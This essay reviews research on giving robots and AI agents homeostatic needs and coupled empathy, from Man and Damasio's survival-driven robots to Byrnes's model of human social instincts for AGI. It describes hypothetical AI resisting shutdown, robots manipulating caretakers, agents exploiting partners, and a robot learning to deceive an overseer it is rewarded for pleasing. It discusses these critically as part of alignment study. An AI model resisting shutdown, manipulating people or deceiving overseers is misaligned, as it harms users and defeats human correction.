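An agent that needs to survive may resist people who want to switch it off or change it. Agents without this need may resist too. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any capable system with a goal would try to keep running, because it could not reach the goal otherwise. But an agent that needs to survive always has a reason to resist, even after finishing a task, while a system that keeps running only to finish the task does not.

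Not every need gives a robot a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose that a robot loses points equal to its loneliness at each step, and that its loneliness averages 0.2. Over the next 100 steps it will lose 20 points if it stays on and none if it is switched off, so a robot that plans ahead would prefer to be off. If the designer adds 1 point for every step, the robot expects to gain 80 points by staying on and will try to prevent shutdown, although its need for company is the same. Man and Damasio, however, want self-preservation to be the machine's overriding goal, so the objection fully applies to their proposal.

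They answer it with empathy. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes their two rules for robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy", and their view that a robot would behave ethically if its feelings were necessarily linked to other people's. The rules don't specify which takes priority when they conflict, whereas Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics explicitly put protecting people above self-protection. A robot that shares a person's distress could also relieve its own by looking away.

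Christov-Moore and colleagues admit that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share people's priorities. They also expect such agents to avoid drastic, irreversible actions. But permanent shutdown is such an action from the agent's point of view. A shared need can also cause conflict, since two parties that depend on the same electricity have a reason to compete for it.

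Shkolnikov would leave the drive unchanged but limit what it can do. Fixed software outside the drive would grant or refuse permissions, and the drive could not change them. This is the most practical of the replies because it doesn't depend on the agent's goodwill, but he has not tested it either. His own first world gives reason for caution, because selection there produced a behaviour that suited the rules but that he had not foreseen.

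### Needing people without caring about them

A robot that needs people has a reason to keep them around, even if it doesn't consider how they feel. Breazeal wanted Kismet to learn how to "manipulate the caretaker" into satisfying its drives. Kismet did not take the person's own state into account, so a person in tears who moved gently would have relieved its loneliness as well as a cheerful one.

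| Agent | What moves it towards others | How the other's welfare enters |
|---|---|---|
| Kismet | Loneliness | Not at all |
| Robot on the play mat | Arousal that touch can calm | Not at all |
| Agents of Khan and Cañamero | A need for touch | Grooming calms the partner, but the groomer acts to meet its own need |
| Agents of Christov-Moore and colleagues, as proposed | A need to keep options open | Only while the other is useful, or counts as part of the self |

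A stronger need can make things worse for the person. A lonely robot might keep a tired owner awake, or learn that looking sad stops her from going out with friends. The adults who comforted the needy robot dog were affected by it, but the robot would have accepted comfort even from someone who was ill or exhausted. A company that earned money from the time customers spent with such a robot would have a reason to make it needier.

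A need for company is still a reasonable place to start, since Tomasello's account of human cooperation also begins with people who depended on one another. But those people could not easily replace a partner who starved, while a robot that can draw comfort from anyone can easily find another partner.

### Whether an unmet need could be a harm

If a machine has needs that can go unmet, it may have welfare, meaning that its life can go well or badly for the machine itself. If welfare consists of pleasant and unpleasant experience, a machine has it only if it can feel. But if welfare consists of getting what one wants, an unmet need might be bad even for a machine that feels nothing. This second view needs some limit, because otherwise a thermostat in a cold room would also be badly off. Kismet's loneliness was a single number, and the twenty-parameter controller did not represent its own need,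 so it is very unlikely that either could suffer.

It would be harder to dismiss the possibility that Man and Damasio's machines feel, since on their theory feelings come from the kind of regulation they want to build. They are cautious, though, and write in a passage quoted by Nerdist that robots might benefit from "acting as if they have feeling" even if they never had full inner experience. People who neglected such a robot would be unable to tell whether it had feelings.

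The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has made a strong case against taking this risk. In 2021 he called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He worries partly that anyone who can copy a suffering program can multiply the suffering. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that machines will suffer. She argues that because people choose what they build, they should not build machines to which they would owe anything.

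A designer could try to avoid the problem by making the needs easy to satisfy. People and animals get hungry and can still live well, so having needs is not necessarily bad. But a drive moves an agent only when something is lacking, so a robot whose needs were always met would have little reason to seek anyone out. Safety makes the conflict worse, because the owner of a robot that needs to survive must be willing to frustrate that need whenever the robot becomes dangerous.

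How We Get To Next's *Robots vs Animals* asks whether people would be comfortable sending out a bomb disposal robot whose code somehow "felt" fear. Fear might make the robot more careful, but its owners have no good reason to add it if a program that merely estimates the danger can be just as careful.

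## Simulated agents whose needs are coupled to a partner's

An agent that needs company can still ignore how its partner is doing. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tried a more direct design, which they call homeostatic coupling, where a partner's unmet need adds to the agent's own drive. Kingson Man and Damasio had earlier argued for robots with vulnerable bodies, and the simulated agents here can starve. The experimenters could also remove the coupling while still letting the agent see its partner's hunger.

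### Reward as relief

The agents learn by homeostatic reinforcement learning, which was proposed as a theory of animal behaviour in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014). The theory derives reward from the state of the body, whereas most reinforcement learning takes reward as given.

Suppose an animal has several internal variables, such as energy and temperature, with current levels *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, and set points *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. Its drive *D* is the distance between the two:

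*D*ᵐ = |*s*₁ − *h*₁|ⁿ + |*s*₂ − *h*₂|ⁿ + …

The constants *m* and *n* control how steeply the drive grows as the animal moves away from its set points. The reward for an action is the fall in drive that it causes:

*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after).

In a simple case, an agent has one variable, energy, and its drive is the square of its distance from the set point. The reward for a meal is the reduction in drive, so the same meal is more rewarding when the agent is further below the set point. Suppose a meal raises energy by 0.1. If the agent is 0.6 below the set point, the meal reduces its drive from 0.36 to 0.25, a reward of 0.11. If it is only 0.1 below, the reward is 0.01. If it is already at the set point, the meal raises its energy too high and the reward is −0.01.

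The agent also has to discount future rewards. Without discounting, the drives in the middle of any sequence cancel out, and the total reward is just the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An agent that starved all day and ate at midnight would score as well as one that ate at breakfast. With a discount factor γ below 1, the total over an endless run is

*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …),

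so the agent does best by keeping its drive low all along, especially in the near future. Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking reward and staying close to the set points are then the same goal.

### The food-sharing task

Yoshida and Man based their simplest task on de Waal's capuchins, which shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, always has food. At each step it either eats or passes food to its partner, which can only receive it. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. High energy has a 10% chance of becoming Low at each step, and Low energy stays Low until the agent gets food. The run ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

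Coupling changes the possessor's drive to

*D* = *D*(self) + *w* × *D*(partner),

where *w* is the weight of the partner's need. Yoshida and Man set it at 0.5 and compared four conditions:

| Condition | Possessor sees the partner's energy | Partner's drive adds to the possessor's |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes |

In the affective condition, the possessor has no information about its partner's energy when it chooses an action, but it gets more reward when the partner's condition improves.

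### One choice worked out by hand

The drive in this task is *D* = −ln *P*, where *P* measures how desirable a state is. High energy has a *P* of 0.95 and therefore a drive of 0.051, while low energy has a *P* of 0.05 and a drive of 2.996. Yoshida and Man did not publish the following calculation, but it uses only their numbers.

Suppose the possessor is well fed and the partner is hungry. If the possessor eats, its energy is certain to stay High and the partner's stays Low. If it passes the food, the partner's energy becomes High, but the possessor runs a 10% risk of becoming hungry. The possessor's expected drive is then 0.9 × 0.051 + 0.1 × 2.996 = 0.346.

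| Action | Own drive | Partner's drive | Total at *w* = 0 | Total at *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.051 | 2.996 | 0.051 | 1.549 |
| Pass | 0.346 | 0.051 | 0.346 | 0.371 |

The lower total is better, so the uncoupled possessor eats and the coupled one passes. The difference between Low and High is 2.944. Passing adds a tenth of this difference to the possessor's own drive and takes *w* times that difference off the partner's share, so passing is better when *w* is above 0.1. An agent that looks further ahead should pass at an even smaller *w*, because a fed partner stays well fed for ten steps on average, while a possessor that becomes hungry can eat at the next step.

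If both agents are hungry, a meal relieves either one by 2.944, so over a single step, passing the food is better than eating it only if *w* is above 1. A possessor with a *w* of 0.5 therefore feeds itself first and then its partner.

### What the agents learned

The trained agents behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. Yoshida and Man trained possessors 20 times in each condition. Without coupling, possessors rarely passed food, even when they could see that the partner was hungry. With coupling, they kept both agents going for long periods. Affective possessors passed food very often, probably because they could not tell when it was needed. Because full possessors could also see the partner's state, they were more likely to pass food when the partner was hungry.

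The same pattern appeared in two larger worlds. The first was a row of five positions with the partner stuck at the left end and the food at the right, so the possessor had to fetch food and carry it across. The second was an open field where both agents could move around, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought it food. Only coupled agents learned to carry out these rescues.

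### Reading a partner's need from its expression

In these experiments, the possessor received its partner's true energy level directly from the simulation. Animals have to infer each other's internal states, so Yoshida and Man then gave each agent an outward expression, a set of five numbers that a small neural network computed from its energy. The network's weights were random but identical in both agents. The possessor had access to its own energy and expression, so it could train a decoder to estimate energy from expression. It then applied the decoder to its partner's expression.

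This table shows how many steps both agents survived in the row of five positions, with 95% confidence intervals. The possessor saw either the partner's raw expression or the energy the decoder inferred from it.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, inferred energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
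| Full, raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full, inferred energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

An agent in this world loses 0.003 energy per step and fails when its energy falls 1 below its set point, so a partner that starts at the set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps. The cognitive possessors evidently let their partners starve. Full possessors did better on average than affective ones, but the intervals overlap, so it is less certain that seeing the partner's state helped here.

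Surprisingly, a possessor coupled to an untrained decoder's meaningless guess about its partner still kept both alive for over 1,000 steps on average. Yoshida and Man suspect this is related to energy varying continuously in this world, but they don't explain it. Feeding the partner always changes its expression, and a random decoder may sometimes decode that change as relief. In other runs it would decode the same change as getting worse, which would fit the very wide intervals.

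### An agent built by hand

Learned neural networks are hard to inspect, so Sanyal built a small, non-learning agent by hand to see exactly where the decision to help comes from (*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, April 2026). The agent simulates the consequences of possible actions and scores each action by the state it predicts for itself, favouring a pleasant, calm state with little shortage of energy. It adds its partner's shortage, multiplied by a weight λ, to its own.

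In the first test, the agent has one item of food and an energy of 0.55, and its partner has an energy of 0.20. The agent eats the food when λ is below about 0.91 and passes it when λ is higher. This threshold is far higher than the 0.1 in the earlier example, where the possessor was well fed. Here both are short of food and a meal gives either of them about 0.25 energy, so the threshold is close to the value of 1 found when both were hungry. After the agent eats, it has 0.79 and its partner has 0.19. After it passes the food at a λ of 0.95, it has 0.54 and its partner has 0.44.

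In the second test, the agent has to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it across a hazard to the other end. With coupling, it delivers the food at the ninth step. The partner's energy ends at 0.27, compared with 0.02 without coupling, and the agent's ends at 0.605 instead of 0.745. Sanyal counts this as a rescue because the partner's energy rises above its starting value, although it is still very low.

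Sanyal then altered the agent in different ways. A sham change to the program did not stop the agent from helping. It stopped helping in both tests when Sanyal disconnected the coupling, or left the connection working but fed it a false reading of the partner's energy. The agent's helping therefore depends on a specific, accurate signal of the partner's need.

Coupling also has limits in harsher conditions. With low energy use, the agent in the corridor helped at every nonzero λ that Sanyal tried, from 0.25 to 1, though its own losses rose sharply at 1. With medium or high energy use and less nourishing food, it delivered no food at any λ. Stronger coupling could not make up for a journey that used too much energy or took too long. The program contains no randomness, and all 64 repetitions of each condition gave the same result, so the figures are exact but describe only a few situations.

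### Whether coupling is just a welfare bonus

A sceptic could say that coupling is only a bonus for the partner's welfare with a biological name. For Yoshida and Man's agents this is correct. If we put the coupled drive into the reward formula, we get

reward = fall in own drive + *w* × fall in partner's drive.

The second term is a bonus for improving the partner's condition. An earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), explicitly describes coupling as a term "in the individual's reward function". Adding this bonus is also very close to a standard method, described in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), in which an agent's reward includes the rewards of others.

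Sanyal denies that his version is "just a relabeled social reward bonus". His planner scores only the agent's own state, which the partner's need has already altered, and removing the partner's effect on that state stops the helping. But removing a reward bonus would also stop the helping, so this experiment cannot distinguish the two. His agent does differ from one with a reward bonus in that the partner's distress also changes its arousal and its estimate of its own energy, so a needy partner might affect choices unrelated to helping. Sanyal did not test for such effects.

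Coupling could make a more distinctive prediction if the partner's hunger competed with the agent's own needs. Keramati and Gutkin chose their formula partly to capture this kind of competition between bodily needs, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour. Suppose that *m* = 2 and *n* = 4, and that the partner's hunger counts as one more need in the formula. A meal brings the partner from 2 units below its set point to 1. If the agent has no unmet needs of its own, its drive falls from 4 to 1, a reward of 3. If it is itself 3 units short of food, its drive falls from 9.85 to 9.06, a reward of 0.79. Feeding the partner would therefore be about a quarter as rewarding for the hungry agent, whereas a fixed bonus would be worth the same in both cases. Both research projects add the partner's need to the agent's own, so neither tests this prediction.

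The weight an agent gives to its partner's welfare can be estimated from its behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, find that observing agents in different groups makes it possible to separate what they want for themselves from how much they value others' welfare. However, this method could not distinguish an agent with a simple coupling from one with an equal bonus, because the two would behave identically.

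The objection mostly undermines the claim that prosocial behaviour "emerges" in these agents, because the designers built in the motive. It is less of a problem for the emotional account, which holds that another's need must affect what the helper values.

### Whether observation had to fail

The failure of cognitive empathy was also built into the experiments. The 2024 version explains that eating is always the best choice for an uncoupled possessor in the food-sharing task, because passing food exposes it to hunger and gives it nothing in return. Any learning method that works properly will therefore teach it to eat, however well it can see its partner. Sanyal admits that when λ is zero, information about the partner cannot affect his agent's choice. These results illustrate Hume's point that knowledge does not move anyone who is indifferent to what it concerns, but they do not measure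 how much cognitive empathy could increase helping when the helper might benefit.

The open field is a weaker test than it appears. Either agent might eventually need rescuing and would then benefit from having kept the other alive, but the agents discounted future rewards too steeply for that benefit to matter, much as Stevens and Hauser argued about animals. The chance of an accident was 1 in 2,000 per step, so the average wait was 2,000 steps. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Yoshida and Man used, a reward that far away counts for about two billionths of its full value.

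In Yoshida and Man's simulations, a run stops when either agent fails. This rule gives an uncoupled possessor almost no selfish reason to keep its partner alive, because the possessor is rewarded only for reducing its drive. Once it is well fed, it has almost no reward left to gain, so it loses almost nothing if the run stops. If it had instead received one point for every step, a possessor that could see its partner's hunger would have had a strong reason to feed the partner, even without coupling.

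Ending the run early when the partner dies may affect coupled agents more. The partner's drive is very high at that point, and the agent loses any later chance to relieve it, which could make coupled agents learn to help sooner. Sanyal let the agent's run continue after its partner died, and his coupled agent still helped, so an early ending is not necessary for the effect.

### Helping for ordinary reward

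When partners can return a favour or punish a refusal, agents can learn to cooperate without any concern for each other. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) reports that selfish agents learned tit-for-tat when they could choose their partners, but learned to always defect when partners were assigned at random.

Later work shows that agents can learn to cooperate even without choosing their partners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent tried only to increase its own reward. It played half its games against another learner and half against opponents with randomly chosen fixed strategies, without being told which. The agents learned to cooperate, but they learned to defect when the researchers removed the fixed opponents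 or told the agents who they were playing.

Varied opponents force an agent to work out during the game which one it is facing and adapt. But an agent that adapts is open to extortion, because a clever opponent can make cooperation just attractive enough to keep it cooperating while taking most of the gains. When two agents that have learned to extort meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation until both cooperate. This supports the intellect-based account, since inference and self-interest were enough to produce cooperation. It also suggests that such an agent would exploit any partner that let it.

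Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separated the effect of predicting a partner from the effect of concern for it in the same game. Their agents weight their own points by 1 − λ and their partner's by λ. Pairs that had learned to predict each other never cooperated when λ was zero, but cooperated in 95% of rounds when λ was 0.6.

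When both partners had the same λ, mutual cooperation passed 50% at a λ of about 0.4. A player with that λ values its partner's points at 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, of its own, which is the level at which cooperating with a cooperator becomes worthwhile even in a single round. These agents looked only one round ahead, so those with no concern for their partner could not take into account that it might cooperate in return. When Albarracin and colleagues let agents with a λ of 0.3 plan two rounds ahead against tit-for-tat, the agents' cooperation rose from 47% to 95%. Planning further ahead can therefore replace some of the concern for a partner if the partner responds to what the agent does.

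Agents whose concern for a partner has a fixed weight can be seriously exploited. Agents with a λ of 0.6 kept cooperating with selfish partners and earned 4.99 points less per round than those partners, out of a possible 5. Better predictions did not protect them, because they had no way to reduce their concern for a partner who exploited them. Yoshida and Man's food-sharing task cannot reveal this problem because the partner in it makes no choices.

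*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent designed to avoid exploitation. The agent learns to estimate how much each combination of moves is worth to itself. It then predicts its partner's reply and judges how the partner would fare by applying the same estimates with their places swapped. It adds the partner's estimated value to its own when cooperating, and subtracts it to form a hostile strategy against partners that do not cooperate. A single agent that switched between these strategies could induce ordinary learners to cooperate.

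Morri and colleagues' agent never sees its partner's reward, but its cooperative strategy still contains something like a bonus for the partner's welfare. The change of sign also shows that understanding a partner does not by itself determine whether an agent will help or hurt it.

The trapped partner in the food-sharing task can neither repay a meal nor punish a refusal, so an agent that cooperates only for returns has no reason to feed it, while a coupled agent does. A safer design might combine coupling with reciprocity, so that the agent keeps some lasting concern for partners that cannot repay but can refuse those that take advantage. The agent would need good judgement to tell them apart.

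### Partners with different bodies

Yoshida and Man's decoder depends on the two agents having the same body. The possessor can read its partner because the same level of hunger produces the same expression in both. Yoshida and Man compare this to animals of the same species. This would not hold between a robot and a person. A robot's face does not go pale when its battery is low, so the robot could not learn to read a person's hunger by studying itself.

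Mohamed and colleagues' agents cannot see each other's rewards. Each agent learns what earns it reward, then judges how well others are doing by applying the same standard to what happens to them. The best of these agents did as well as agents that could see everyone's true rewards in two games, one where some agents must pull a lever at a loss to themselves so that others can escape from a room, and one where agents must clean a river so that apples keep growing. They earned less in a third game, where agents must leave enough apples for the trees to recover.

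In the main experiments, however, every agent gets its reward from the same events. If agents are rewarded for different things, the observer estimates the reward it would have received in the other's place. For example, a robot that heat cannot damage would conclude that a person holding a hot pan was fine. The method of Morri and colleagues requires only that both players have the same actions and rank the outcomes in the same way, which is less similarity, but people and machines may not meet even that condition.

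A designer could instead train the decoder on pictures of people's faces and their own reports of hunger or pain, so the robot would not need a human body. But in the simulation an agent's expression always follows its true energy, whereas people smile through pain, complain more than they need to, or fall asleep. Sanyal's agent gave no help when its information about the partner was wrong, and a robot might likewise fail to help someone whose need is hidden. A robot that overestimated need would reward people for exaggerating.

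Even with an accurate decoder, the agent responds to its reading of a person's state rather than to the state itself. It could therefore reduce its own drive by making the person look better when they are not, or by avoiding signs of distress. The simulated possessors could do neither, because they could not look away and their partners' expressions improved only with food.

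## Byrnes's model of human social instincts and its use for AI

Yoshida and Man's agents either received their partner's energy level from the simulation or decoded it from an expression that their own bodies would have produced. People can't access each other's states this directly. But if someone phones to say that a friend has broken her leg, the news can hurt immediately, although nothing in the caller's voice resembles a broken leg. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, has been trying since 2019 to explain how a brain can produce this reaction. He published his hypothesis in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024).

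### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem is mainly the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts out almost blank and learns throughout life. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its circuits come from the genes. It makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, which is roughly what a reward function does for a learning machine. Byrnes calls these built-in rewards and punishments innate drives. This use of "drive" is wider than usual, since it covers the pain of a burn as well as hunger. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* endorses the division and explains that the steering part determines what the learning part has to learn.

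The difficulty is getting the steering part to respond to something learned. The thought "my friend is in pain" is a pattern of activity in the cortex, and genes cannot specify that pattern in advance. The hypothalamus does not represent concepts such as "friend" or "phone call". Yet some of these unlabelled patterns must be able to trigger a fixed circuit, while very similar ones must not. For example, news that one acquaintance finds you attractive can feel entirely different from the same news about another.

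### From a spider to another person's feelings

The first of the four ingredients in Byrnes's solution is a set of innate detectors. One circuit in the brainstem responds to small, skittering shapes and sets off alarm. It is crude, so a centipede may trigger it and a motionless, odd-looking spider may not. Other detectors respond to human faces, voices, gaits and touch, and Byrnes proposes that they all switch on a single signal that roughly means "thinking of another person".

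The second ingredient is the short-term predictor, a small circuit that learns which thoughts go with an innate reaction. Byrnes places it mostly in or near the amygdala. When a spider triggers alarm, the predictor links the alarm to whatever the cortex is representing then, such as the idea of a spider or a corner of the basement. Later, the thought alone can trigger the alarm, so a woman who is told there is a spider behind her tenses up without seeing it.

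*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) explains why this matters for reward. Because the predictor feeds back into the steering part, believing that a spider is nearby brings a real punishment even when she can't see it, which gives her a reason to keep away from it. If the steering part punished her only for spiders she could see, she could end the punishment by closing her eyes, and would soon learn that an unseen spider is nothing to worry about. A thought can bring a reward in the same way, for instance when someone realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment.

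The third ingredient is involuntary attention. If the woman was daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider appeared, the predictor could wrongly link alarm to Taylor Swift. The detector therefore also pulls her attention to the spider, which ends the daydream before the predictor learns anything. Byrnes thinks the steering part can also turn off a predictor's learning while attention is elsewhere.

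The fourth ingredient is a brief reading of another person's feeling. One of the woman's predictors learns from her own bodily feelings a trivial association between the idea of being tense and actually being tense. When she notices her boss Zoe, the "another person" signal comes on, and for a fraction of a second her brain stops attending to her own body and stops updating this predictor. Her cortex is now occupied with Zoe, so any feeling it represents is probably one she associates with Zoe. If Zoe looks stressed, the predictor signals stress, and the steering part can attribute that stress to someone else. Another predictor, which learns from what she sees, may meanwhile signal her own dread of a tyrannical boss.

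This reading works much like Yoshida and Man's decoder and does not require the woman to imagine being Zoe. It also limits what a social instinct can respond to, because the steering part has signals for pain or tension but none for what Zoe believes or sees.

### Friends, enemies and being noticed

To turn the reading into a motive, Byrnes adds two more quantities. One is how far the brain treats the other person as a friend or an enemy. The other is how important the encounter seems, which he identifies with the jump in bodily arousal on noticing the person. He gives diagrams rather than an equation, but a simple version would be

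*reward* = *friendliness* × *importance* × *apparent pleasure*.

In this example, friendliness and apparent pleasure range from −1 to 1, and importance from 0 to 1. If a friend (0.8) is in severe pain (−1) and the encounter is moderately important (0.5), the reward is −0.4, which is a punishment. If an enemy (−0.8) is in the same pain, the reward is +0.4. The weight on the partner's need therefore varies from person to person in Byrnes's model and can be negative, whereas Yoshida and Man fixed it at 0.5.

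The effect also depends on whether the other person is thinking about you:

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy reward: you are glad to hear that she got the job | Approval reward: you are pleased when she thanks you for your advice |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude reward: you enjoy hearing that he got a parking fine | Provocation reward: you enjoy teasing him until he loses his temper |

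Byrnes argues that the desire for approval needs no extra mechanism. When someone looks you in the eye or says "hey", your detectors respond strongly, and that person is almost certainly thinking about you. If they seem pleased then, they are often pleased with you, so you learn to want them to like you as well as wanting them to be happy.

People might differ in these two desires because the circuit turns on in different situations for different people. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but barely to a voice across the room would mostly learn to seek approval. Byrnes tentatively predicts that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will care more about status relative to compassion, but he has not checked this.

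### Why empathy might fade

*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that mammals get empathy by default from the general design of their brains, because "I am happy" resembles "someone else is happy" and a brain that values one should tend to value the other. Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that the two situations are not very similar and brains easily learn to feel differently about them.

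Suppose a boy loves ice cream, and seeing his sister eat one at first makes him expect a pleasure of 0.5, but he gets no ice cream himself. If his brain corrects a fifth of its error each time, the expectation drops to about 0.05 after she has eaten ten. Byrnes's general rule is that a desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward, so the boy will go on enjoying his sister's pleasure only if his reward function rewards him for it. The pause in learning matters for the same reason, because without it the predictor would learn that her pleasure brings none to his own body.

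A rival explanation is that the brain cannot easily separate a person's own emotions from other people's. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* proposes that people model others' emotions with the same circuits that register their own. Empathy would then be on by default for anyone who seems similar, and a switch would turn it off for enemies. But people can usually tell whether they or someone else stubbed a toe, so at least part of the brain makes the distinction.

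Byrnes makes a good case that something must sustain sympathy, but it need not be an innate circuit. The boy's sister is more likely to share her ice cream when she is happy, and ordinary rewards like this could sustain some of his pleasure in her happiness. Such rewards are less likely to explain sympathy for a stranger who can never give anything back.

### Evidence and counterexamples

There is little direct evidence for the circuit, and nobody has located its neurons. Byrnes is very confident about the two-part division, the detectors and the predictors, and fairly confident about the other two ingredients, but he describes his specific social circuits as speculative. He guesses that the "another person" signal comes from the medial preoptic hypothalamus, which contains the loneliness neurons in mice, although he treats loneliness as a separate drive. He suggests finding the cells that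 detect faces and then testing the cells they connect to one by one.

Byrnes does not treat the rat experiments as proof, since rats might free a companion because they find a happy squeak rewarding, which would not require reading its feelings. He also found no evidence either way on whether rats go out of their way to hurt rats they dislike. The brains of the offenders with psychopathy responded almost normally once they tried to share others' feelings. This fits the idea that attention matters, but it would also fit many other theories.

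In the comments on *Social drives 1*, a reader listed feelings that do not seem to belong in the table. People feel guilty about things that nobody will ever discover. They can pity a wounded enemy soldier, and they can envy a friend's prize. Byrnes answered each case:

- **Private guilt:** a person can be sure that nobody will find out and still feel a trace of the fear of being caught. She may also punish herself because she has learned that people are less angry with a wrongdoer who has already suffered.
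- **Pity for an enemy:** the friend-or-enemy setting can flip within a second or two as attention moves, say from the soldier's uniform to his wound.
- **Envy:** this is not a social feeling at all but frustration about something desirable and out of reach. A child who sees another drinking juice is unhappy for the same reason as one whose usual juice has run out.

The answer about envy is the most persuasive, because it explains why the same frustration occurs with nobody else present. The answer about enemies is weaker, because if the setting can change at any moment, the model can explain both pity and gloating but can't predict which will occur until someone can measure the setting separately.

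The reader complained that Byrnes seemed to be adding parts to the model as he went, and suggested tests. One was to record the activity of people's facial muscles while prompting them to alternately admire and condemn the same person. Byrnes doubted that such experiments were worth the time, since he could easily explain either result. He also acknowledged the risk of making up explanations afterwards, and said that much of his answer was low-confidence brainstorming. His doubts are reasonable, but if the model can explain either result, neither result supports it.

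### Which AI systems the model applies to

Byrnes wants to use the model for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do more or less anything people can do. He has in mind a future "brain-like" AGI that would learn much as the cortex does and act on desires shaped by reward. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he considers three kinds of system:

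| System | Would it have something like approval reward? |
|---|---|
| Language model | It shows some of the same behaviour, because it imitates people |
| Reinforcement-learning agent, including brain-like AGI | Only if programmers put it into the reward function |
| Idealised maximiser of a fixed goal | No, because the usual theory has no place for it |

Researchers disagree about whether the considerate behaviour of language models will last as the models become more powerful. Byrnes, who does not expect language models to become AGI, does not take a side. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that a language model produces a given sentence almost entirely because a person would write it in similar circumstances, whereas a brain-like AGI would produce it as part of a plan that past rewards had taught it to want. In July 2026, Byrnes was still arguing that language models get their abilities mostly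 from imitation. The leading systems of 2026 are language models, and his proposal is for brain-like AGI, which nobody has built yet.

Most importantly, approval reward might lead an agent to behave well when nobody is watching. Suppose a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever she sees her robot obeying a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want her to notice it obeying, which gives it no reason to obey when she is away and some reason to deceive her. Approval reward, by contrast, responds to a person's own thoughts, so someone who imagines a friend's disapproval feels bad even when alone, and over time comes to take pride in being honest.

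Byrnes thinks approval reward also leads people to stop helping in ways the other person dislikes, and makes long plans bearable because someone saving for a car can feel proud today. A machine with approval reward might likewise defer to people and accept changes to its goals. But he told a reader of the same post that he had "strong concerns that Approval Reward won't work on AGI".

### How sympathy goes wrong

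A person who feels sympathy is punished when a friend suffers, and she can end the punishment by helping. *Social drives 1* lists five other ways to end it: she can stop thinking about the friend, think about her without really seeing her as a person, come to see her as an enemy, see her as unimportant, or believe that she is fine. In the invented example, persuading herself that the friend's pain is mild (−0.1 instead of −1) reduces the punishment from 0.4 to 0.04. She can do this in a moment, while driving the friend to hospital might take all afternoon.

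Byrnes therefore tries to explain why anyone keeps looking. He suggests that people enjoy being seen as compassionate, that anxiety holds their attention on a problem, and that they have separate drives towards love and company. *Does empathy have limits* summarises an essay by the psychologists Daryl Cameron, Michael Inzlicht and William Cunningham, who likewise argue that the apparent limits of empathy reflect people's choices among competing goals. Byrnes would reward a machine for paying attention to people. That would make looking away less attractive, but it would not stop the machine from wrongly concluding that everyone is well.

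Sympathy also lets other people control whoever feels it. Someone who fakes distress convincingly can get help he does not need, and even sincere people have an incentive to feel whatever brings help. Byrnes notes that approval has the same weakness, since flattery can be faked too. The friend-or-enemy setting offers some protection, because a person who realises that she is being exploited can stop treating the exploiter as a friend. Albarracin and colleagues' easily exploited agents had no such protection. But in Byrnes's model, a person who comes to see someone as an enemy also enjoys his suffering.

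A third problem is that sympathy responds to how people feel, which may conflict with what they want. Sympathy gives people some motivation to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drinks, or to put her in a machine that simulates a happy life, even if she has refused. Byrnes thinks it also contributed to lobotomies. More often, people give others what they would enjoy themselves. They may also help one person at another's expense, or relieve someone today in a way that harms her later. Byrnes thinks this is the main thing the psychologist Paul Bloom gets right in *Against Empathy* (2016), although he thinks the "rational compassion" that Bloom prefers grows largely out of sympathy. *How the case against empathy overreaches* (2023) argues that critics draw unwarranted conclusions from evidence about how people's empathy works.

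Approval reward discourages these intrusions, because it feels bad to imagine how a friend would react to finding the drug in her drink. Byrnes thinks approval reward is usually the stronger influence in people.

### The 2026 proposal

In *My AGI safety research* (end of 2025), Byrnes described two rough plans. Programmers could shape an AI's desires directly, for example by making it want to obey the law, or they could give it a reward function based on human social instincts. He developed the second plan in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), his main work on the subject that year.

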